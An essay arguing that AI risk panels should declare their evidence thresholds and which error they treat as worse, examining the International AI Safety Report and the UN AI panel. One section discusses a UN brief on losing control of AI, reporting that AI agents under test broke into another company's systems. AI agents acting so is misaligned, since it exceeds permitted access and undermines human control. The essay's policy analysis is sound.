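# Should AI risk assessments state their evidence thresholds and which errors they treat as worse?

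## Why does an evidence threshold depend on which error is worse?

In a risk assessment, a panel of experts reviews the evidence about a possible harm and tells governments and the public what that evidence establishes. Panels have done this for chemicals and medicines for decades, and some now do it for artificial intelligence (AI). Evidence about AI is rarely complete when a panel has to report, so its members need some view of how strong the evidence must be before they state a finding, meaning a claim they present as established. That required strength is the evidence threshold.

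A panel might have to decide in early December 2026 whether to state that "AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks", where AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). These were successful break-ins, as the statement requires, but the counts do not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

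The British evidence on cyberattacks changed within a month. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding and fixing rapidly growing numbers of vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. AI may be letting more attacks succeed, or it may only have become the favourite tool of people who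 would have succeeded anyway.

The panel can make two errors. If it states the finding when AI agents have not raised the rate, it has raised a false alarm (a "false positive"). Governments then spend money on the wrong defences, and people take the panel's next warning less seriously. If it withholds the finding when the rate has risen, it has missed a risk (a "false negative"), and organisations that would have tightened their security don't. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold causes more false alarms and fewer missed risks, and raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both, and the panel is withholding the finding while it waits for that evidence.

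### Rudner's argument

The standard explanation of why evidence alone can't settle where the bar should be comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) wanted to identify a value judgement that even a flawless scientist would have to make in the course of the work. He therefore set aside some weaker arguments. Everyone already agreed that values lead people to have a science at all and to study one problem rather than another, and that scientists bring their human biases into the laboratory. Defenders of value-free science replied that the first two choices come before the science starts, and that the biases are a fault good scientists try to minimise.

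He argues that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough, to warrant accepting it. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be mistaken.

Rudner illustrated the last step with two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. An inspector might test both with the same sampling method, yet would want far more assurance about the drug. How sure we need to be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". His drug hypothesis is a claim of safety, so the danger of missing a poison increases the evidence needed to accept it. When a panel is deciding whether to announce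 a risk, the claim is one of danger, so the harm from missing a real risk reduces the evidence needed.

Researchers commonly report an effect when it is "significant at the 5 per cent level", meaning that if there were no effect, a result at least that extreme would occur no more than one time in twenty. A laboratory that adopts this level because everyone else does has still accepted a particular trade-off between the two errors. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook to the effect that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels. (His own gloss on the 5 per cent level was loose. It limits how often a test reports an effect when there is none, not the chance that a particular reported effect is false.)

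Richard Jeffrey rejected the argument's first step, holding that scientists need only assign probabilities and can leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Isaac Levi rejected the last step. According to Douglas's account in *Values in Science*, Levi held that scientists should weigh evidence by shared "canons of inference", such as simplicity and explanatory power, and should ignore the harm a mistake could do to society.

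Levi's rule describes practice poorly. Particle physicists demand extremely strong evidence before they announce a discovery, which is reasonable because a delay does little harm. Doctors may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a new treatment when the disease is deadly and no other treatment exists. Douglas observes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that hospital emergency rooms accept very many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to avoid convicting the innocent.

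A follower of Levi could answer that the emergency doctor only *acts* as if the patient were having a heart attack and need not believe it. That objection has some merit, but a panel also acts when it publishes a finding, since people will rely on the finding and the panel can roughly foresee what they will do. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument and rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers. The argument is strongest for panels, whether or not it holds for a lone researcher.

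### Judgements made before the finding

Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the danger Rudner had described, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Both men were concerned with that final decision. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same risk much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and pick a model to interpret them.

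Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with it for two years, examined slides of their livers for tumours, and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and pathologists later re-examined the same slides twice. Among the 50 female rats given the middle of the three doses, the original reading found tumours in 20. A second reading, which the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned in 1980, found them in 27, and a third, in 1990, found them in 9.

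The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading disagreed on how to classify what they saw and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers than one who calls every borderline growth a cancer. Hiding the dose from the pathologists should help, because any bias would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike. In this study the dose could not be hidden completely, because the two higher doses had left liver damage visible on the slides.

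The paper industry had asked for the 1990 reading, and Maine relaxed its water standards based on it. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone's values influenced the count. Douglas's case does establish that experts had real latitude in classifying the data and could foresee who would be harmed if they classified it wrongly. That narrower claim is enough for her purpose.

The choice of model mattered even more. Some toxicologists assume that dioxin has a safe dose, below which it causes no cancer. Others assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The rat experiments could not show which assumption was right, because a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, and regulators responsible for millions of people care about even smaller rises. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin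 in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

Tests of AI models also leave room for judgment. Researchers often send a model a set of dangerous requests and count its harmful answers, and somebody has to rule on the borderline ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge will record a higher harm rate from the same model. In the cyberattack case, somebody has to decide whether a break-in counts as AI-assisted when the intruder used a chatbot only to write the deceptive email.

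An evidence threshold can depend on which error is worse without permitting wishful thinking. In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas distinguished two roles for values. In the direct role, someone believes a claim because the world would be better if it were true, and she rules that out when scientists are judging what is true. In the indirect role, values help decide "what should count as sufficient evidence for the claim". Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, sharpens the distinction by separating the values themselves. How bad it would be for AI agents to be driving up cyberattacks has no bearing on whether they are, but how bad it would be to stay silent if they are affects how much evidence to ask for.

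### From two costs to one bar

The argument so far shows whether the threshold should be higher or lower, and a little arithmetic gives its value. We hold the earlier judgements fixed and let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the risk is real. We assume that the panel can either state the finding or stay silent, and we count only the harm from errors.

If the panel states the finding, it errs when the risk is not real, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected cost (the cost of the error multiplied by its probability) is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, it errs when the risk is real, and its expected cost is *p* × the cost of a missed risk. Stating the finding is the cheaper choice when

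(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm < *p* × cost of a missed risk.

Now let *L*, the loss ratio, be the cost of a missed risk divided by the cost of a false alarm. Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm leaves 1 − *p* < *pL*, and so

*p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so a panel can set it without estimating the damage from a wave of cyberattacks in pounds or dollars.

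| Loss ratio | Cost of each error, in arbitrary units | Bar | Expected costs exactly at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 9 | missed risk 9, false alarm 1 | 10% | stating: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9; silence: 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| *L* = 1 | missed risk 1, false alarm 1 | 50% | stating: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5; silence: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| *L* = 1/4 | missed risk 1, false alarm 4 | 80% | stating: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8; silence: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

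Researchers who study medical decisions arrived at the same formula, although doctors have not widely adopted it. A doctor who cannot run any more tests must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic solution by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Because *B* and *H* are differences between outcomes, this version also drops the simplifying assumption that correct decisions have no downsides. A correct warning may have harmful effects too, so its benefit depends on how much worse the outcome would have been without it.

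Kaur reaches the same conclusion from AI testing. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release the model only while the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*, which is a probability of 1/(1 + *L*).

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold implies how much worse one error is than the other. A panel that applies a 95% threshold to every finding because it thinks weighing errors is not its job still acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed risk, though it may never have held that view. Magnus notes that the values built into a scientific convention can belong to an institution, or to people long gone who chose the convention for reasons nobody remembers.

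The same ratio also sets the threshold for announcing that there is no risk. If *L* is 9 and the panel must announce either that there is a risk or that there is none, it can announce a risk once the probability passes 10%, but can announce no risk only when it is at least 90% sure of that. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, describes a similar asymmetry in cancer screening, where someone who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than a false diagnosis may accept weaker evidence for telling a patient that she has the disease than for telling her that she does not.

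### Same evidence, opposite findings

Suppose two panels read the Japanese and British evidence, classify it in the same way, and both put the probability that AI agents have raised the rate of successful cyberattacks at 60%, an invented but not unreasonable figure. The first panel thinks a missed risk is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, stating the finding has an expected loss of 0.4 and withholding it has one of 5.4, so the panel reports that AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks. The second panel thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed risk. If a missed risk counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.6 for stating the finding and 0.6 for withholding it, so this panel reports that the evidence does not establish the effect.

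The two panels agree on the facts about cyberattacks but disagree about which mistake is worse. One panel states the finding if it is at least 10% likely to be true, and the other only if it is at least 80% likely, so their reports conflict when the probability is between those thresholds. More data on break-ins might eventually end the dispute, since both panels would state the finding at 90% and neither would at 5%. A minister who read both reports would naturally conclude that the experts disagree about cyberattacks, because neither report mentions which mistake its panel considers worse, a question on which she may have her own views.

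A low threshold can also mislead readers. Under the formula, the first panel should state a finding at a probability of 15%, even though its own members think the finding is probably false. That is a sensible policy for warnings, and smoke detectors work the same way. But most readers take "the panel finds that" to mean something close to "it is true that", so they would be misinformed. The formula determines only when a finding is worth stating, so a reader who has just the finding cannot tell whether the panel believes it or is warning about a possibility.

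Rudner pointed towards a remedy when he wrote that objectivity requires becoming "precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". Applied to AI panels, this would mean publishing, alongside the findings, the evidence threshold each one had to meet and how much worse the panel considered one error than the other. The minister could then see that her two reports agree on the evidence but differ over values, and could consider how she would weigh the errors herself.

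## What do international AI risk assessments now say about their thresholds?

Governments have two main international scientific assessments of AI risk. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. The other is by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which issued a preliminary report in July and a shorter "thematic brief" on loss of control over AI in September. Neither the panel's preliminary report nor the published rules for the Safety Report state how strong evidence must be before a finding is presented. Both assessments do comment on uncertainty, delay and balance, and some of those comments guard against one error more than the other.

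### Who writes the assessments

The Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has ultimate responsibility for it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. An advisory panel of experts, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback on drafts. Civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also review the drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio says careful analysis of these risks is especially valuable partly because they are highly uncertain, and that uncertainty also makes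 the report's choice of threshold more important.

The UN General Assembly set up its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The UN does not have to approve its findings. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, so any agreement between the two assessments is not fully independent.

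Neither mandate settles what the evidence threshold should be. Writers who may not recommend policy still have to decide how sure to be before stating that a risk exists.

### Good sources and broad agreement

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the Safety Report's principles and procedures. Writers should evaluate evidence objectively and cite only "high-quality sources", not all of which will be peer-reviewed. They should acknowledge the limits of the evidence, state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. A writer could follow all these sensible rules and still not know whether three good studies are enough to state that AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks.

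The UK government wrote the procedures for the first report and planned to review them before any further reports. The first report followed them, according to the UK government (2025). The notice that accompanies the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (UK government, 2024), was last updated in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. Its change log records a new list of advisers but no new procedures.

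Under those procedures, the chair has the final say on the content, including the wording. Advisers who disagree with his decision may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair therefore sets the evidence threshold for any disputed finding. Readers would learn from a footnote that an adviser dissented, but they might not learn whether she interpreted the evidence differently or wanted more of it.

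The UN panel handles disagreement by stating in a disclaimer that its report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. (The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".) The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists as well as consensus.

Consensus is a count of the experts who agree, not an evidence threshold, and those experts may each have a different threshold. Suppose ten experts all think the cyberattack finding is 60% likely to be true. Six would state any finding that is more likely than not, and the other four want 80%. If a chair asks whether to include the finding, six will say yes and four will say no, and the chair may well report that experts are divided about cyberattacks, even though all ten agree on how likely the finding is.

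### Findings without confidence ratings

The UN panel gives no confidence ratings for the findings in its preliminary report, so readers have to infer its confidence from the verbs. The panel writes that advanced AI "may" allow novices to carry out attacks, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could" undermine democratic accountability. Readers can't tell from the report which of these findings the panel is more confident in.

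The panel must have had some evidence threshold in mind, because it lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity and its full environmental impact. On biological weapons, the panel states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered agents, but classes the actual extent of the risk as poorly understood. This is a good way to report partial evidence because it separates what the panel accepts from what it doubts. The panel could have improved it by explaining why the evidence was enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

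The panel's evidence threshold also seems to vary. Another item on the list is how individual interactions with AI add up to effects on society such as "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of the collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The panel calls this pathway poorly understood, yet its executive summary states, without a "may", that persuasive AI content is contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity. The panel is stricter about productivity. It accepts that AI brings gains on well-defined tasks but does not conclude that whole economies will gain.

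Someone could infer from this pair that the panel accepts weaker evidence for harms than for benefits. I doubt that the pattern holds.

The panel was just as strict about one harm, job losses, and it calls the potential benefits of AI "enormous". Members may have had different thresholds in mind when they drafted different passages.

Writers can also avoid stating an evidence threshold by making a weaker claim. Bengio and colleagues write that malicious actors are using AI tools to assist in cyber operations, citing security analyses by AI companies. The UN panel reports much the same about criminals. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that this use occurs. Establishing that AI agents raise the rate of successful attacks would require an estimate of how the attackers would have fared without AI. The weaker wording protects the writers from raising a false alarm, but a hurried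 reader may mistake it for the stronger claim.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

These are roughly the harms of a false alarm and of a missed risk. The match is imperfect because acting early can also fail when the risk is real, if the government chooses a useless measure. Bengio and colleagues name both harms but do not say which is worse, so they give no value for *L* in the formula for the threshold, 1/(1 + *L*). An official who thinks the two harms are equal could quote their paragraph to support acting once a risk is more likely than not, and one who thinks waiting is 20 times as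 bad could quote it to support acting at a probability of about 5%.

The writers have a good reason to leave this out. Policymakers have to resolve the dilemma, and scientists who weighed the harm from bad regulation against the harm from AI would come close to recommending a policy. But the writers face a version of the dilemma first. Their task is to set out what is known about AI risks and highlight the remaining gaps, so they have to decide which suspected risks count as known. If they require strong evidence, they will list many of these risks as gaps, and a government that acts only on what is known will then do less.

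The UN panel adopted the dilemma from the Safety Report, which it cites, but put more emphasis on the danger of waiting. In its executive summary, the panel mentions only that danger, which is that the evidence policymakers need might arrive too late for them to act. The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* includes the same warning under the name "evidence challenge". In the governance chapter, the panel adds that the alternative to waiting is to decide "with insufficient scientific grounding", but does not say there what harm that could do. A minister who reads only the summary therefore learns why missing a risk is dangerous, but not why a false alarm could be. In effect, the summary treats missing a risk as slightly worse than a false alarm, whether or not the panel intended this.

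The panel adds that mistakes in governing AI are "not always reversible". This would justify a lower evidence threshold for stating risks if the harm from missed risks were harder to undo than unnecessary rules. That is plausible for a pandemic but less obvious for job losses. Rules can also be hard to undo, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by "entrenching" bad ones.

### What "balanced" commits the UN panel to

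The UN panel opens its preliminary report by promising a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Members could keep that promise while using very different evidence thresholds, even though it seems to commit them to treating overstating and understating risk as equally bad.

On the narrowest reading of "balanced", the panel promises only that its hopes and fears will not affect what it believes. This is Douglas's rule against using values in the direct role. A panel can follow that rule whichever error it considers worse, so "balanced" in this sense does not describe how the panel weighs errors.

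Taken more literally, balance would mean that both errors count equally, so *L* is 1 and the panel states a risk whenever it is more likely than not. Equal weighting is still an error weighting, and an odd one to apply to every risk. The panel would have to treat failing to warn of a catastrophe as no worse than warning of one that never comes, and it would withhold a finding it thought 40% likely, however grave the harm.

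Many scientists would probably take balance to mean following their field's usual standards. If those standards amount to a 95% threshold, the panel treats a false alarm as much worse than a missed risk, even though its members feel neutral.

The preliminary report also covers the benefits of AI. Suppose the panel required 80% certainty both for "AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks" and for "AI tutors improve exam results". Treating good and bad news alike would help it avoid accusations of optimism or pessimism, but it would still be treating a false statement as four times as bad as the omission of a true one. Omitting a benefit also has different consequences from omitting a risk. AI companies will advertise a benefit that the panel omits, whereas fewer people have a commercial interest in publicising a risk, although security firms do.

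The narrow reading fits the panel's words best, since they concern how it evaluates data, not how it decides what to report. But the word "undue" implies that some caution in one direction might be justified, and the panel does not say how much.

### The brief on loss of control

The UN panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe case. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty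 about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The panel declines to predict a loss of control, which guards against a false alarm, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty as reassurance. That refusal guards against a missed risk, because readers who are given no probability estimate may conclude that the event is improbable. The panel is right that not knowing how likely an event is does not make it less likely.

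The panel also says that halting the incident is "no assurance" that humans will keep control of more capable systems. That wording is accurate, because people might well have stopped these agents whether or not they will be able to stop much more capable ones, so we learn little about the future from their success. "No evidence" would have been too strong. Failure would have given everyone more reason to worry, so success must be at least slightly reassuring.

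A panel in this position can announce that the risk is real, announce that it is not, or do neither, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose it had said that it would announce the risk above a probability of 80% and rule it out below 1%. Readers could then infer from its silence that it put the probability between 1% and 80%. That range is wide, but anyone who had taken the silence to mean that the danger was negligible would know that they were wrong. Without published thresholds, readers are left to guess what the silence means. A panel that thinks no number is defensible could still describe what evidence would lead it to make either announcement.

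Overall, the panel guards more carefully in its press release against missing a risk than against raising a false alarm. It does separate what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it gives overlooked cybersecurity practices as the "default interpretation". But it warns readers twice against feeling reassured and never as directly against feeling too alarmed. It also states flatly that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and does not say how much evidence it required for so broad a claim. Leaning this way may be right when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, but the panel does not give that as its reason.

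### The dispute over the brief's neutrality

Two weeks after the brief came out, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief's neutrality was only presumed. They quote a passage in which the panel notes that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible and others dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, before concluding that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". They argue that this framing serves to justify concern about the models, and that companies' liability for misconduct is already a sufficient ground for action that does not depend on a contested story about catastrophe.

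The criticism has merit because the lack of a reliable estimate does not by itself support any conclusion. People who mainly fear false alarms will say that a scientific brief should leave out extinction until there is better evidence, while people who mainly fear missed risks will say that the brief must discuss it. The panel discussed it, as the second group would want, and presented the result as a description of the state of knowledge.

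Tucker and colleagues also object to the choice of incident and to language that they think shifts the blame from companies to models. These disputes are about classification, like the pathologists' disputes over borderline tumours. The same event can be classed as misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or as careless security by a company. A panel's choice between these descriptions influences its findings before it weighs any evidence.

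There is still a good case for the brief. Leaving extinction out would also have taken a side, that of the experts who dismiss the idea, and the panel's mandate is to document disagreement. The critics call the catastrophic scenario "scientifically contested", which is close to the panel's account. Panel members also addressed the danger of false alarms. According to *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on an AFP report, Bengio distinguished at a UN event that day between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "reasonably infer", on which experts still disagree. Joëlle Barral, a panel member from Google DeepMind, said at the same event that stoking fear was not much help.

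The brief describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, but notes that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. A court cannot repair such a loss afterwards, so a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it still needs some view of how likely it is. The critics are right that a government can act against careless companies without that view, but it needs one to decide how far to go beyond ordinary liability.

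The panel could answer the charge of presumed neutrality by explaining why it discusses an outcome whose likelihood it cannot estimate. If its members think that missing a severe loss of control would be far worse than raising a false alarm about one, they could say so in one sentence, and Tucker and colleagues could then dispute that judgement directly. The brief is still an "advance unedited version", and the panel plans to post updated versions.

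## What would a panel have to declare?

The UN panel could have answered its critics with one sentence about which error it considers worse. But a minister who wanted to know why the panel stated one finding and withheld another would need a declaration, meaning a published statement of the panel's evidence thresholds and how it weighs different errors. The idea comes mostly from writing on science advice in general. Its supporters there have said more about why experts should be open about values than about what they should publish.

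### Where the proposal comes from

In 2013, eighteen journal editors attacked a draft European Commission policy on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. They objected that the policy would presume both that evidence of harm in animals is relevant to people and that these chemicals have no safe dose. Forty-one scientists replied in an editorial titled "Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed".

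Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argued that neither side could have kept science and values apart. The 41 scientists said that disregarding animal evidence was unworkable, and whether they were right depends partly on which error one thinks is worse. A regulator that waits for human studies will raise fewer false alarms, but it can't act until a chemical has measurably harmed people, and it will miss harms that are rare, subtle or slow to appear. Elliott and Resnik therefore want scientists to be as open as possible about the values and interests that may influence their work. They think the dispute over safe doses would have been clearer if both sides had explained how much evidence they required, and what kind.

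Elliott and Resnik's proposal is broader than a declaration because it also covers money and politics. An investigative report had found that 17 of the 18 editors had ties to regulated industries. The proposal is also less exact, because it does not require anyone to state a number. A reader objected that the evidence stays the same whatever people use it for. In *Transparency of Values in Science*, Elliott and Resnik (2014) agreed and replied that only the amount of evidence required varies. For example, a plaintiff in an American injury case wins if her claim is more than 50% likely, a much lower standard than scientists typically require before they publish.

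A declaration might have helped in the dispute over James Hansen's testimony to the US Congress in 1988. Hansen, a climate scientist, said that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet, and several colleagues thought he had gone too far. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, treats this as a disagreement about the evidence threshold. Hansen thought the stakes justified drawing a conclusion, and his critics wanted a higher standard to protect trust in science. That probably explains part of the dispute. But one critic, Danny Harvey, also warned that the warming might not continue, so he may simply have thought Hansen's claim less probable. If both men had published their probability for the claim and their threshold for asserting it, Congress could have seen where they disagreed.

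In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, Elliott (2020) argues that openness can take many forms and separates eight questions about it, including what to disclose, to whom, when and by what route. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, adds the question of how much work experts must do for their audience. A panel that printed "L = 1/4" in an appendix would make its weighting available, but few ministers would understand it. They could understand "We would rather miss a real loss of jobs than report one that is not happening." Metzen's most demanding form of transparency, accountability, would also require the panel to answer people who object to that sentence.

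In AI, Kaur asks for something close to a declaration, but for a single test rather than a panel's report. Kaur's 22-row template is for reporting red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. One row is for the evidence threshold, along with the loss ratio and the prior odds (the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe) from which the tester derived it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for research papers, under which researchers would explain what their claim does and does not imply, when others may rely on it and what should prompt a revision.

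Others have argued about how high the bar for evidence should be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that governments may systematically neglect certain risks if they demand too much evidence before they regulate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. A panel could use these arguments to choose its bar, but readers wouldn't know which bar it had chosen unless the panel told them.

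### A declaration about jobs

Suppose an invented panel has to decide whether to state that AI has cut entry-level employment, a subject on which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not yet draw confident conclusions. The panel has evidence of a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young US workers in jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs made up largely of tasks that AI can do. It also has evidence of effects near zero in Denmark. Danish firms can buy the same AI models as American ones, so the Danish result gives the panel some reason to suspect that something else, such as higher interest rates, hurt the young Americans. After discussion, the panel puts the probability that AI has cut entry-level employment in the United States at 60%, and publishes this declaration:

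| Part | The panel's entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | By June 2026, AI had reduced the number of US workers under 26 in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with what the number would have been without AI. |
| Finding | Stated. We put the probability at 60%. |
| Evidence threshold | We state this finding if we think it more than 50% likely. |
| Error weighting | We treat the two errors as equally bad (*L* = 1). A false alarm would steer young people away from work they could have had, and a missed risk would leave them training for jobs that are disappearing. |
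| Who decided | The panel's 12 members, by eight votes to four. |
| When | In March, before we commissioned the review of the evidence. |
| What would have changed the finding | Evidence that employment fell just as far in similar jobs that AI cannot do. On the same evidence, a judgement that a missed risk is less than two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. |
| Dissent | Four members accept the 60% but consider a false alarm four times as bad as a missed risk. They would have withheld the finding. |

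If the four dissenters had been the majority, the panel would have used *L* = 1/4, and its bar would have been 1/(1 + *L*) = 80%. Its report on the same evidence would have read, "The evidence does not establish that AI has reduced entry-level employment in the United States."

Those dissenters should also say that they think the effect is more likely than not to be real. Otherwise many readers would take the withheld finding to mean that young workers are safe.

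### What each part is for

A panel has to state its hypothesis precisely before anyone can judge the evidence for it. According to Elliott, the US Environmental Protection Agency once defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance that interferes with hormones, whereas the World Health Organization and others required it to cause adverse health effects. A study may establish interference without establishing harm, so a chemical could count as an endocrine disruptor under one definition but not the other, even if everyone agreed on how strong the evidence must be. "AI has cut entry-level employment" is similarly ambiguous. If young people who would have become programmers became nurses instead, AI has reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs but not the number employed. The invented panel might be 60% sure of the narrow claim in its declaration and only 30% sure of the broad one.

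Although the bar and the error weighting imply each other, a panel should publish both so that readers can check whether a bar inherited from a scientific convention matches the weighting the panel claims to hold. The panel should also publish its reasons for the weighting, since readers may dispute them. An economist might argue, for example, that young people who avoid programming because of a false alarm will mostly find other good jobs, so the panel should have chosen a higher *L*.

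The date shows whether the panel could have chosen its bar to suit a finding. A panel that already knows its probability is 60% can get either result by setting the bar at 50% or 80%. For this reason, Kaur wants testers to register their decision criteria in advance. The safeguard is weaker for a panel, because its members have usually read much of the literature before they are appointed. A panel can still set weightings for broad kinds of harm before drafting begins, then log any later change and the reason for it. Some changes are legitimate, such as raising *L* after learning that people who miss out on a first job earn less for decades.

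Readers should know who chose the weighting of errors, regardless of who ought to choose it. Under Navaie's code, the members of a committee that withholds dangerous research material would sign a public log, so that critics know whom to challenge. A panel could likewise name the people who set its weighting.

Experts should also explain what evidence would have convinced them of a different claim, a requirement that Metzen draws from Douglas's work. This part is the hardest to fake because later events can test it. Suppose a panel says it would have reached a different finding if employment had fallen just as far in jobs AI cannot do. If new data show that it did, and the panel repeats its finding anyway, readers can point out that the panel is ignoring its own standard.

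The UN's climate panel offers a precedent for handling dissent. Its reports may set out alternative interpretations and attach comments from authors or reviewers who disagree, according to Bommasani (2025) in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. An AI panel should ask each dissenter for two numbers, a probability and an evidence threshold, so that readers can tell whether a disagreement is about the labour market or about which mistake is worse.

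### One policy, many labels or a table

A panel could publish a single policy for the whole report, such as "We state any risk that we consider more likely than not". The policy takes one line, and the panel can adopt it before seeing the evidence, which makes it hard to adjust to suit a favoured finding. The employment finding, at 60%, would meet this threshold. But the same threshold would apply to both grave and minor harms.

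Sorting harms into a few classes would solve most of that problem. Navaie grades researchers' duties this way, with the lightest for exploratory ideas, which need little more than clear labels, and the heaviest for claims that people use to justify releasing a model or making policy. A panel might use a bar of 50% for harms that a government could later reverse and 10% for harms that it could not. Members would then argue about which class a harm belongs in. They could reasonably ask, for example, whether someone who misses a first job ever fully recovers, but they could study that question.

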